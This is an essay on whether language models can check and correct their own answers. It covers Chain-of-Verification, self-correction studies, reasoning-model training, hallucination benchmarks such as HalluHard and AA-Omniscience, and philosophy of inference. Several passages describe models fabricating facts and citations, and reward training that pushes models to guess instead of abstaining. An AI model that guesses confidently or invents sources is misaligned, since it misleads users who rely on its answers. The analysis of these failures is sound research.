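A model may approve a whole draft even though it would reject one of the claims in it, as GPT-4 rejected its own false factors. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that makes use of this. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the draft's claims, answers them, and rewrites the draft to fit the answers. In the paper's example, a model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg as politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, it answers Chicago, Queens and Boston, so it keeps only Trump of the three.

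The main experiments used Llama 65B, which Meta released in 2023. On 56 questions that asked for lists of this kind, the share of names that were correct rose from 17% to 36%. The method cut the average number of wrong names per list by 77%, from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of correct names by 36%, from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker could support rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3.

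Much of this improvement came from deleting claims. But on a set of 418 questions with several short answers each, the share of expected answers that the model gave rose from 38% to 46%, so the review must have added correct answers too.

Llama answered about 70% of the individual questions about names correctly, but only 17% of the names in its lists were right. Writing a list is harder because the model has to recall people who fit a description, while a question about a birthplace already names the person.

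Two details of the method made a difference:

- **Hiding the draft.** In biographies, 60.8% of facts were right when the model could see its draft while answering the questions, and 63.7% when it answered each one separately. This fits Tsui's finding that models often miss errors in their own text. Adding a step in which the model compared each answer with the draft brought the figure to 71.4%.
- **Asking open questions.** On a harder set of lists, 22% of the final names were right when the model asked itself open questions, and 19% when it asked yes/no questions. ChatGPT tended to agree with any fact in a yes/no question, whether or not it was true.

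Schwartz asked ChatGPT a yes/no question, "Is Varghese a real case". He could instead have asked which case appears at the page cited for *Varghese*. The correct answer is *J.D. v. Azar*. ChatGPT might have made up something else, but any answer other than *Varghese* would have given him a reason for doubt.

On very rare facts, which a model may never have learned, Perplexity, a system that searches for sources, still did better than Llama with verification.

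### Reviewing without the right answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-examined earlier reports that models could correct their reasoning. In some of those experiments, software compared each answer with the correct one and let the model try again only when it was wrong. Repeated guessing could raise accuracy under these conditions, even if the model couldn't recognize its own mistakes.

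The researchers repeated the experiments with and without this help. Without it, the models themselves had to choose whether to keep an answer.

| Model and test | Before review | After review that stops at the right answer | One round without help | Two rounds without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
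| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

The instruction to "find problems with your answer" probably contributed to these losses because it implies that there are problems. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When given the instruction, it wrote that it had miscalculated his spending. It wrote something similar about a party budget that really was wrong, and then corrected it, so its admission of a mistake didn't indicate whether it had made one.

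The losses were smaller with more neutral instructions. On 200 of the mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.5% before review and 90% or 91% after two rounds, depending on the wording. This drop of one to three problems is too small to show that review did harm. The evidence that review failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it generally makes answers worse.

Review can also seem more helpful than it is when the first prompt states the task less clearly than the feedback prompt does. One Self-Refine task asked the model to write text using a list of concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly state that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. Madaan and colleagues reported that ChatGPT covered 44% of the concepts before review and 67% afterwards. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, a later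 version of the model covered 81.8% in its first draft and 75.1% after review.

Review also takes several responses, so a fair test should compare it with a method that uses the same number. Huang and colleagues compared a debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticized each other's solutions, with a vote, in which the model solved the problem several times without any criticism and the most common answer won. A single response was right 76.7% of the time. With nine responses each, the debate reached 83.0% and the vote reached 88.2%.

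### When repairs outnumber new errors

Whether review helps depends on how many answers it repairs and how many it spoils. Let a be the share of answers that were right before review. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that review makes right, and the spoiling rate, s, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Review then repairs (1 − a)r of all answers and spoils as of them, so

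gain = (1 − a)r − as

GPT-4 began with an accuracy of 95.5%. Suppose that review spoils 5% of right answers and repairs every wrong one:

gain = 0.045 × 1 − 0.955 × 0.05 ≈ −0.003

Out of 1,000 answers, review corrects all 45 errors but creates about 48 new ones. Accuracy falls slightly even with a perfect repair rate, because review can also spoil some of the 955 answers that were already right.

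Review helps only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a), which rises steeply as a model gets better.

| Accuracy before review | How many times higher than the spoiling rate the repair rate must be | Highest spoiling rate that avoids a loss, if review repairs 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30% |
| 75% | 3 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 95.5% | 21 | 1.4% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% |

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published an equivalent formula and measured both rates for 11 models. On school mathematics, Llama 3 8B corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers and changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it also corrected only 23.9% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. With Llama's rates, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy would have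 fallen by about five points.

The rates also depend on the prompt. The figures for Llama come from asking the question again. A prompt that encouraged Llama to trust its answers lowered both rates, to 32.9% and 6.5%, while one that urged it to look for errors raised them to 47.9% and 22.3%. By the formula, the first prompt gives a gain of about five points and the second a loss of about two, so researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Rewording the prompt seldom improved both rates at once, though training could.

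If one round of review helps, more rounds may help further, up to a limit. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that if r and s stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches

r/(r + s)

whatever it was at the start. This has the same form as the limit in Miranda's two-state model of errors in a long text. Llama's rates give a limit of 84%, well above its starting accuracy, while GPT-4 Turbo's give 88%, which is below its starting accuracy. The formula also explains why the experiments that used the right answers looked so promising. Software that prevents the model from changing a right answer makes s zero, so accuracy can only rise, and the limit is 100%.

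A model could also avoid losing accuracy by reviewing only the answers it is unsure of. Suppose it has given 1,000 answers, 45 of them wrong, and review corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. Reviewing everything corrects about 14 answers and spoils about 48. If the model instead uses a fairly good confidence score to select 100 answers, 25 of them wrong, and the rates stay the same, review corrects about eight and spoils about four. In practice, right answers that the model is unsure of may be easier to spoil than other right answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) adds that an uncertain answer may still be wrong after another attempt.

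### Answers that are easy to check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might require that x₁ is true or x₂ is false. With 20 variables there are more than a million combinations, but checking one only requires going through the list.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, compared SAT with several other tasks, using models from four companies. The other tasks included multiple-choice questions from two difficult tests, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which covers many kinds of reasoning, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level questions. The paper reports repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all answers. The rates in the table, calculated from these, are the share of wrong first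 answers that were repaired and the share of right first answers that were spoiled.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before and after | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BBEH | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| BBEH | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
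| HLE | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| HLE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, all five models improved significantly, and review removed about two-thirds of their errors on average. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On each of the two multiple-choice sets, only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved significantly, although the average across models rose on both. A small gain may mean little, as Claude's result on HLE shows. Review made more than three-quarters of Claude's right answers wrong, and its accuracy rose only because it had so few right answers to begin with.

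Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate how easy it was to check answers to each of the 23 kinds of task in BBEH. Review tended to help more on tasks whose answers were rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). For instance, it raised accuracy by 7.9 points on sorting words and lowered it by 4.3 on recommending movies. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic puzzles whose answers were rated harder to check than average. Those puzzles were also rated as requiring the most reasoning, and review tended to help more on tasks that required more reasoning.

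The SAT result is open to an objection like the one Huang and colleagues raise. The first prompt included an instruction to satisfy every clause, but only the review prompt included an instruction to check the clauses one by one. Although the review added no facts about the problem, some of the gain might have appeared in the first answer if the first prompt had included the same instruction. The study also didn't compare review with extra attempts or a vote among several answers.

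Newer models still differ in how much they gain from reviewing their answers. *SIRIS* (2026) tested whether models could tell when errors in a simulation made its recommendation invalid, then had them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors, raising its judgment score by 12 points. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, for a gain of one point. Counting only the corrections would make Terra's review look far more useful than it was.

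### What a gain shows about self-monitoring

A review shows that a model is monitoring its answers only if it does better than a fresh attempt, because answering again can correct many errors without any checking. For example, a model might face 100 easy questions that it gets right 95% of the time and 100 hard ones that it gets right 30% of the time. If it answers them all twice, without seeing its first answers the second time, about 26 wrong answers will become right and about 26 right answers will become wrong, on average. Accuracy stays the same, but the model has corrected 34% of its errors and spoiled only 21% of its right answers. This difference arises because hard questions produce both more errors and less stable answers.

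A model's second answer may be more accurate for reasons other than reviewing the first. The second attempt may give the model more opportunity to reason. GPT-4, for example, made far fewer errors on questions about prime numbers when it reasoned before answering. If an experimenter had collected the quick answers first and called the reasoned ones a review, the gain would have been enormous, even though GPT-4 didn't need to see its first answers. A second attempt may also score higher only because it fixes the answer's format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that this explained most apparent self-correction in models with up to 12 billion parameters.

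In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked models whether solutions they had got wrong were right, and also tested whether they could correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognized 10% of its errors but corrected 29% when told to check its work. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% and corrected 27%. Claude must have corrected many errors it hadn't recognized when asked, and Li suggests that it did so by accident while solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's 82% is hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

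The SAT results are better evidence of monitoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 74% of its wrong assignments and spoiled none of its right ones, which would be very unlikely if it were changing answers regardless of whether they were right. It could apparently tell which of its answers were wrong. But it could have checked anyone else's assignment by reading the clauses too, so the result isn't evidence of introspection. It is also little evidence that Claude could recognize an invented court case, because a legal question, unlike a SAT problem, doesn't contain the facts needed to check the answer.

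A model that doesn't become more accurate after reviewing its answer may still be able to monitor itself, because it may recognize that an answer is wrong without being able to find the right one. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models their wrong solutions and the correct answers, then had them write hints for another attempt without giving the answer away. The hints raised accuracy by only 4.4 points on average. The models didn't need to detect their errors, but they still couldn't write hints that prevented most of them.

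When a model detects an error that it can't fix, the best response is often to withdraw the answer. Accuracy counts a withdrawn answer the same as a wrong one, as the abstention tests by Kalai and colleagues showed. A better test of review would let the model keep, change or withdraw each answer, and count how often it does each for right and wrong answers.

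## Do models trained to think before answering fabricate less?

A reasoning model can review its work without a separate prompt. Partway through a chain of thought, it may write "Wait, let me check that" and redo a calculation before answering. Models learn to make these checks through training that rewards correct answers, often after they have seen examples of long chains of thought. The same reward can also teach them not to say "I don't know".

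### What the reward teaches

The training starts with problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several chains of thought for each problem, and the program scores each chain 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. A common version of the method then compares each score with the average for that problem. It makes the tokens in above-average chains more likely and the tokens in below-average chains less likely.

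Suppose all eight chains for a problem make the same early mistake. Six carry it through to a wrong answer. In the other two, the model writes "wait" and corrects it. Only those two receive the reward, so the model becomes more likely to stop and recalculate at similar points, even though nobody labeled the mistake or the correction. But the reward covers the whole chain, so it also reinforces pointless checks of answers that were already right.

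Now suppose the model answers a factual question eight times. One answer is a lucky guess, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". The table shows how far each response scores above or below the average, first under the usual rule and then under a rule that deducts a point for a wrong answer.

| Response | How many | No penalty for errors | One point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.875 | +1.5 |
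| Wrong | 5 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.125 | +0.5 |

Under the usual rule, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so training discourages both equally. Accuracy tests favor guessing for the same reason. If none of the eight answers to a question is right, they all score 0, so the model doesn't learn to decline questions it can't answer correctly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from Song and colleagues that this kind of training can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

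### Does the checking correct anything?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined how eight openly available reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, solved problems from five mathematics tests. They used another language model to find every point in a chain of thought where the reasoning model reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first one as reflection.

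More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The small share of corrections understates how useful reflection was. If the first answer is right, a good check should confirm it. Models also return to the same answer several times. In 100 chains that people checked by hand, the software had found 426 possible answers, or about four per chain. A chain that fixed its mistake and then confirmed the new answer twice would count as one correction and two confirmations. The change in accuracy is a better measure. Reflection raised accuracy for all eight models, whereas GPT-4 had lost accuracy when researchers prompted it to review its mathematics. However, the gain was small relative to the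 amount of text the models spent on reflection.

The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. If doubt about an answer triggered this reflection, we would expect the reverse.

Kang and colleagues then trained two small models on chains cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on the longest chains scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The researchers suggest that longer chains show a model several routes to the same solution.

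However, this experiment was unlikely to teach the models to correct wrong answers. Every training chain ended with the right answer, even when the researchers had cut it after the first attempt, so the first attempts must have been right. The training data therefore had many examples of confirming an answer but few or none of correcting one.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, also found that checks after an answer rarely led to a substantial revision. They sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 types, mostly with the help of a language model. They classed most checks after an answer as looking over a step, rather than working out why it failed or changing strategy. When they prompted for richer reflection in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, the models got 43 right. This suggests the models could have fixed many of these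 errors themselves. But all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, so the result doesn't show how often the same prompt would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Changing course before answering

Both studies concentrate on what happens after a model has written down an answer, while *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) looks at what happens before. It studies Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that reasons without writing anything. Huginn passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. At each step, researchers can read off which answer it would give if it stopped there.

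When a multiple-choice question asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, Huginn first favored "fish", then switched to "echinoderm", the right answer. Across 260 questions, each with the options in 25 different orders, it switched from one leading answer to another in 32% of cases, usually from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a switch than in cases without one.

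Cui and Ye conclude that the model can notice that it is wrong and recover, but their evidence is weaker for noticing than for recovery. The early leading answer may be a half-finished calculation, and a process that improves with more steps will often replace it without detecting any mistake. The researchers also didn't test whether accuracy fell when the model was prevented from switching answers. When it did switch, the new answer was right only 52% of the time.

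The result is compatible with those on written chains of thought. Kang and colleagues count a change of course before the first answer as part of reaching that answer, so their figures leave out any corrections made before it. Reasoning models may make most of their useful corrections before they commit to an answer, which would also fit the finding that GPT-4 did better on questions about primes when it worked through them before saying yes or no.

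Cui and Ye also removed the right option from each question. Huginn's probabilities then stayed spread out through all 30 steps. Its internal state therefore differed when no option was right. A model could use that kind of signal to abstain, but Huginn had no way to do so in this test.

### Early results on facts

Thinking can't supply a birthday that the model never learned, so the most it can do there is help the model to abstain.

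The first results were discouraging. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes its tests of those models, reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The figures in the last column are correct only if the other two columns are shares of all the questions.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
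| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The newer o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but also hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong, which fits the fall in the last column. A later reasoning model can therefore have more knowledge and still guess more often. The table doesn't show whether thinking before answering reduces fabrication, because all three models are reasoning models.

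DeepSeek, by contrast, reported that its reasoning model R1 improved on the factual questions in SimpleQA. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the discrepancy in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* by comparing three ways of training a reasoning model. Some developers train on examples of long chains of reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning, some use reinforcement learning alone, and some use only examples, usually written by a stronger model. The table gives the accuracy of a related model without reasoning training, or with reasoning switched off, then that of the reasoning model.

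| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Examples, then reinforcement | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples, then reinforcement | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Examples only | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
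| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models with both training stages improved on both tests, while those with only one stage mostly got worse. Yao and colleagues found two recurring faults in the reasoning of the one-stage models. Sometimes a model tried several approaches that rested on the same mistake, and sometimes its final answer didn't match its reasoning. Probes also recovered less information about uncertainty from the activations of the one-stage models, and more from those of the models with both stages. Some kinds of reasoning training may therefore weaken the internal signal a model would need to detect its own uncertainty.

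These models come from several companies and vary greatly in size and training data as well as in recipe. A controlled test would apply all three recipes to one starting model. Yao and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so R1's 28.5% doesn't show how many of the other questions it declined to answer.

AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models decline to answer when they should. It combines 20 sets of questions, many of which have no good answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. Models with reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than those without it, even in mathematics and science.

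Later models don't all follow that pattern. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking switched on, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. In general, models were better at declining questions about invented items than about obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure painting leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess. A faintly familiar name had a similar effect on Claude when it made up a paper and attributed it to Andrej Karpathy.

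### Long answers with citations

The main test in HalluHard is closer to how people use chatbots for research. It has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, scientific papers and programming, and another language model, playing the user, asks two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, the whole response counts as a hallucination if it contains an invented package, function or installation command.

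By this standard, a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the claims are false. The table compares versions of the same model with and without thinking, and no version had web access.

| Model | Law | Scientific papers | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% → 46.9% | 91.1% → 87.3% | 92.8% → 83.8% | 50.3% → 41.2% | 71.8% → 64.8% |
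| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% → 33.5% | 79.4% → 75.3% | 72.7% → 74.0% | 36.8% → 32.2% | 58.8% → 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4% → 55.7% | 90.1% → 88.6% | 89.0% → 88.1% | 67.8% → 74.6% | 75.8% → 76.8% |

Thinking lowered the average rate for both OpenAI models and made no real difference to DeepSeek's. Thinking for longer didn't reliably help. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no thinking, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. At higher effort, GPT-5.2 and Claude also cited more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong. The rate is a share of claims, so it can fall while the number of false claims in an answer rises.

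Searching the web made a bigger difference. It cut the average from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking. On questions about scientific papers, the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose source didn't support them fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Bad references are the clearest fabrications. Even with search, a model can attach an invented detail to a real paper, which is harder for a reader to catch.

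### Knowing less and guessing less

The newest models in the HalluHard paper date from late 2025. For newer ones, the most useful source is AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is

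wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A separate score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a model that declined every question would score 0. That would have placed it fourth among 36 models when the test came out.

The table converts published results into approximate counts per 1,000 questions. Fable 5.2's count of wrong answers comes from subtracting its net score of 67 from its accuracy of 79%. Its results are from a revised test, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

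| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 390 | 490 | 120 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 390 | 390 | 220 | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 160 | 220 | 620 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 650 | 220 | 130 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 670 | 240 | 90 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% |

Jackson and colleagues found that a model's general ability didn't reliably predict its hallucination rate. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 made about 100 more errors per 1,000 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly than either, but it also made fewer errors.

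Knowledge and guessing both rose between the two Fable models released before the revision. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2% against 65.4% for Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 also guessed at more of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and the two changes canceled out in the net score. OpenAI's o3 had differed from o1 in much the same way.

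Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy or were public. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and the highest net score. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Both are capable models, and Martindale (2026) reports in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that Carbon narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 in benchmarks.

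The gap between Carbon's 4% and Fable 5.2's roughly 57% is very large for models near the top of the field. Carbon's net score is no higher than third place's 64, so it got at most about 66% of the questions right. Given its 4% rate, it got at most about 4.5% wrong, whatever its accuracy. So out of 1,000 questions, Fable 5.2 gives at least 130 more right answers than Carbon and at least about 75 more wrong ones.

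Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For example, if Carbon's accuracy were 50%, it would give about 20 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, compared with Fable's 120. Carbon would then be the better choice if a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as a right answer did good.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on that measure at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the figure needs to be read alongside accuracy.

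Overall rankings can hide these differences because some already include hallucination in the score. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the company's general index and credited part of Argon's gain to fewer hallucinations. The October version of the index, which also changed several other tests, gives avoiding hallucination 5% of the total. Astra leads Argon on that version by 57 to 50. Two models with the same total may therefore differ both in ability and in how readily they guess.

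None of these comparisons isolates the effect of thinking, because the models differ in many other ways. However, the leaderboard includes Fable 5.2 at three levels of effort. Its accuracy rises from 77% at high effort to 78% at extra-high and 79% at maximum, and its net score rises from 64 to 65 to 67. These figures imply hallucination rates of about 57%, 59% and 57%, which are too close to tell apart after rounding. With more thinking, Fable 5.2 found a few more right answers, but when it didn't find the right answer, it was about as likely to give a wrong one.

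## Must a reasoner be able to check itself?

The arguments from fabrication assume that a system which can't notice its own errors doesn't reason, but no number of fabrications can establish that premise. If a reasoner must be able to notice all its errors, nobody qualifies. Someone who believes that a minus times a minus makes a minus will repeat the mistake when they check their algebra. If noticing some errors is enough, many language models qualify. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, corrected most of its wrong answers to satisfiability problems without making any of its right answers wrong. A critic who wants to exclude models but not people has to say what kind of checking is necessary for reasoning, and why.

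### Boghossian's Taking Condition

The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives the best-known defense of a requirement like this in *What Is Inference?* (2014). Under his Taking Condition, someone who makes an inference must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. In his example, a person remembers that it rained last night, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that they are wet.

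The condition separates inferring from merely having one thought after another. If the thought of rain always reminds a man of his wedding, the first thought causes the second, but he hasn't inferred anything, because he doesn't take the rain as evidence about his wedding. If models think purely by association, as Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager suggest they might, they don't infer by this condition.

The Taking Condition also explains why some combinations of thoughts seem absurd, such as "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think they are." In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil argues that any good theory of inference has to explain what is wrong with this, but he doesn't think the theory also has to satisfy the condition.

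Even if Boghossian is right, his Taking Condition doesn't require a thinker to notice errors. A gambler who sees a roulette wheel land on black six times and concludes that red is due takes the run of blacks to support his conclusion. He meets the condition, though the inference is bad and he may never find out. The critics' premise follows only if we add that anyone who can take premises to support a conclusion can also tell when they don't, which the gambler can't do, at least about roulette.

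We also cannot tell from a model's text whether it meets the condition. A model can write "therefore" between two statements without internally representing a connection between them. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the model's activations, as Ferrando and colleagues did in their work on familiar names.

### Where the checking has to stop

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", a short dialogue that causes trouble for conditions like Boghossian's. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple argument about a triangle:

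- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees to C and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on forever.

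Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do. If that belief works as an extra premise, the thinker must also believe that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end. At some point a thinker has to move from premises to conclusion without first adding a belief that the move is a good one.

Boghossian knows about the regress and suggests that taking might consist in following a rule of inference. But a rule is general, and working out that it applies to a particular case looks like another inference. He concludes that we may have to treat rule-following as something we can't explain in simpler terms. Wright (2012) agrees that the Taking Condition leads to this conclusion, and thinks we should therefore drop the condition. He compares inferring with acting for a reason. A woman who takes an umbrella because it is raining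 acts for a reason, and she doesn't also need to judge that rain is a good reason to take one.

The critics' premise leads to a similar regress. If a conclusion counts as reasoned only after the thinker has checked it, and checking is a kind of reasoning, then the check needs its own check. A critic can avoid this by requiring only that the thinker be able to check. But then a model that could have checked its answer and didn't would still count as reasoning, so an unchecked fabrication wouldn't show that it doesn't reason.

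Everyday inferences are another problem for the taking condition. In a later paper, Boghossian himself describes what he calls "inference 1.5", where an adult thinks of the rain and immediately concludes something about the streets. The adult doesn't seem to ask whether the rain supports the conclusion, though they could. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't plausibly account for all the knowledge we think we get by inference. Defenders of the condition have to say either that these quick conclusions aren't inferences or that people take premises to support conclusions without being aware of it. Critics of language models can't easily limit the second answer to people, because a model might do the same.

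### Children and animals

Boghossian also describes "inference 1.25", the kind that children make. Jack is playing hide-and-seek with Jill, sees her bicycle, and draws a conclusion about where she is hiding. A young child may not understand what it means for evidence to support a conclusion, but most people would say Jack has worked something out.

Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey (2016) tested inferences of this kind in young children in *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*. They hid a sticker in one cup of each of two pairs, then showed the child that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has only a 50% chance. Three-year-olds chose the certain cup more often than chance, but children of two and a half didn't. Young children are poor judges of their own minds, though. In a 1970 study, John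 Flavell and colleagues asked preschoolers how many pictures they would remember, and the children predicted about twice as many as they recalled.

Some animals also seem to reason by exclusion. In a 2004 study by Josep Call, great apes knew that one of two cups contained food. When the experimenter shook one cup and it made no sound, they tended to choose the other.

These examples are evidence against a strict requirement, because a child can apparently rule out a cup while badly misjudging her own memory. But she can still notice some errors, as when she looks in a cup and finds it empty. Some animals also seem to have information about whether they remember something before they are tested. In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001), Robert Hampton let monkeys decline a memory test in exchange for a less attractive reward, and they scored higher on the tests they chose to take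 than on those they had to take. The cases therefore show that inference doesn't depend on accurate self-assessment, but they don't show that it could work without any self-assessment.

### Other people's arguments

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2017), in *The Enigma of Reason*, argue that people evolved the ability to reason so that they could justify themselves, persuade others and judge whether to be persuaded, rather than to correct their own beliefs. On this view, someone who defends a weak argument until another person objects is reasoning normally. There is little harm in starting with the first argument that comes to mind, since a listener's response will show whether it needs improving.

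Mercier tested part of this with Emmanuel Trouche and with Johansson and Hall, who had used a card trick to swap photographs. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), people solved logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then judged arguments that supposedly came from other participants, one of which was really their own. Among those who didn't notice that the argument was theirs, more than half rejected it (56% in one experiment and 58% in another). They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong, so they weren't just disagreeing with whatever they thought a stranger had written.

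Language models show a similar asymmetry, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot. Training data probably explains it, whereas Mercier and Sperber explain people's failure by what arguing is for. But if people who miss flaws in their own arguments still reason, a critic can't disqualify a model as a reasoner just because it misses flaws in its own text.

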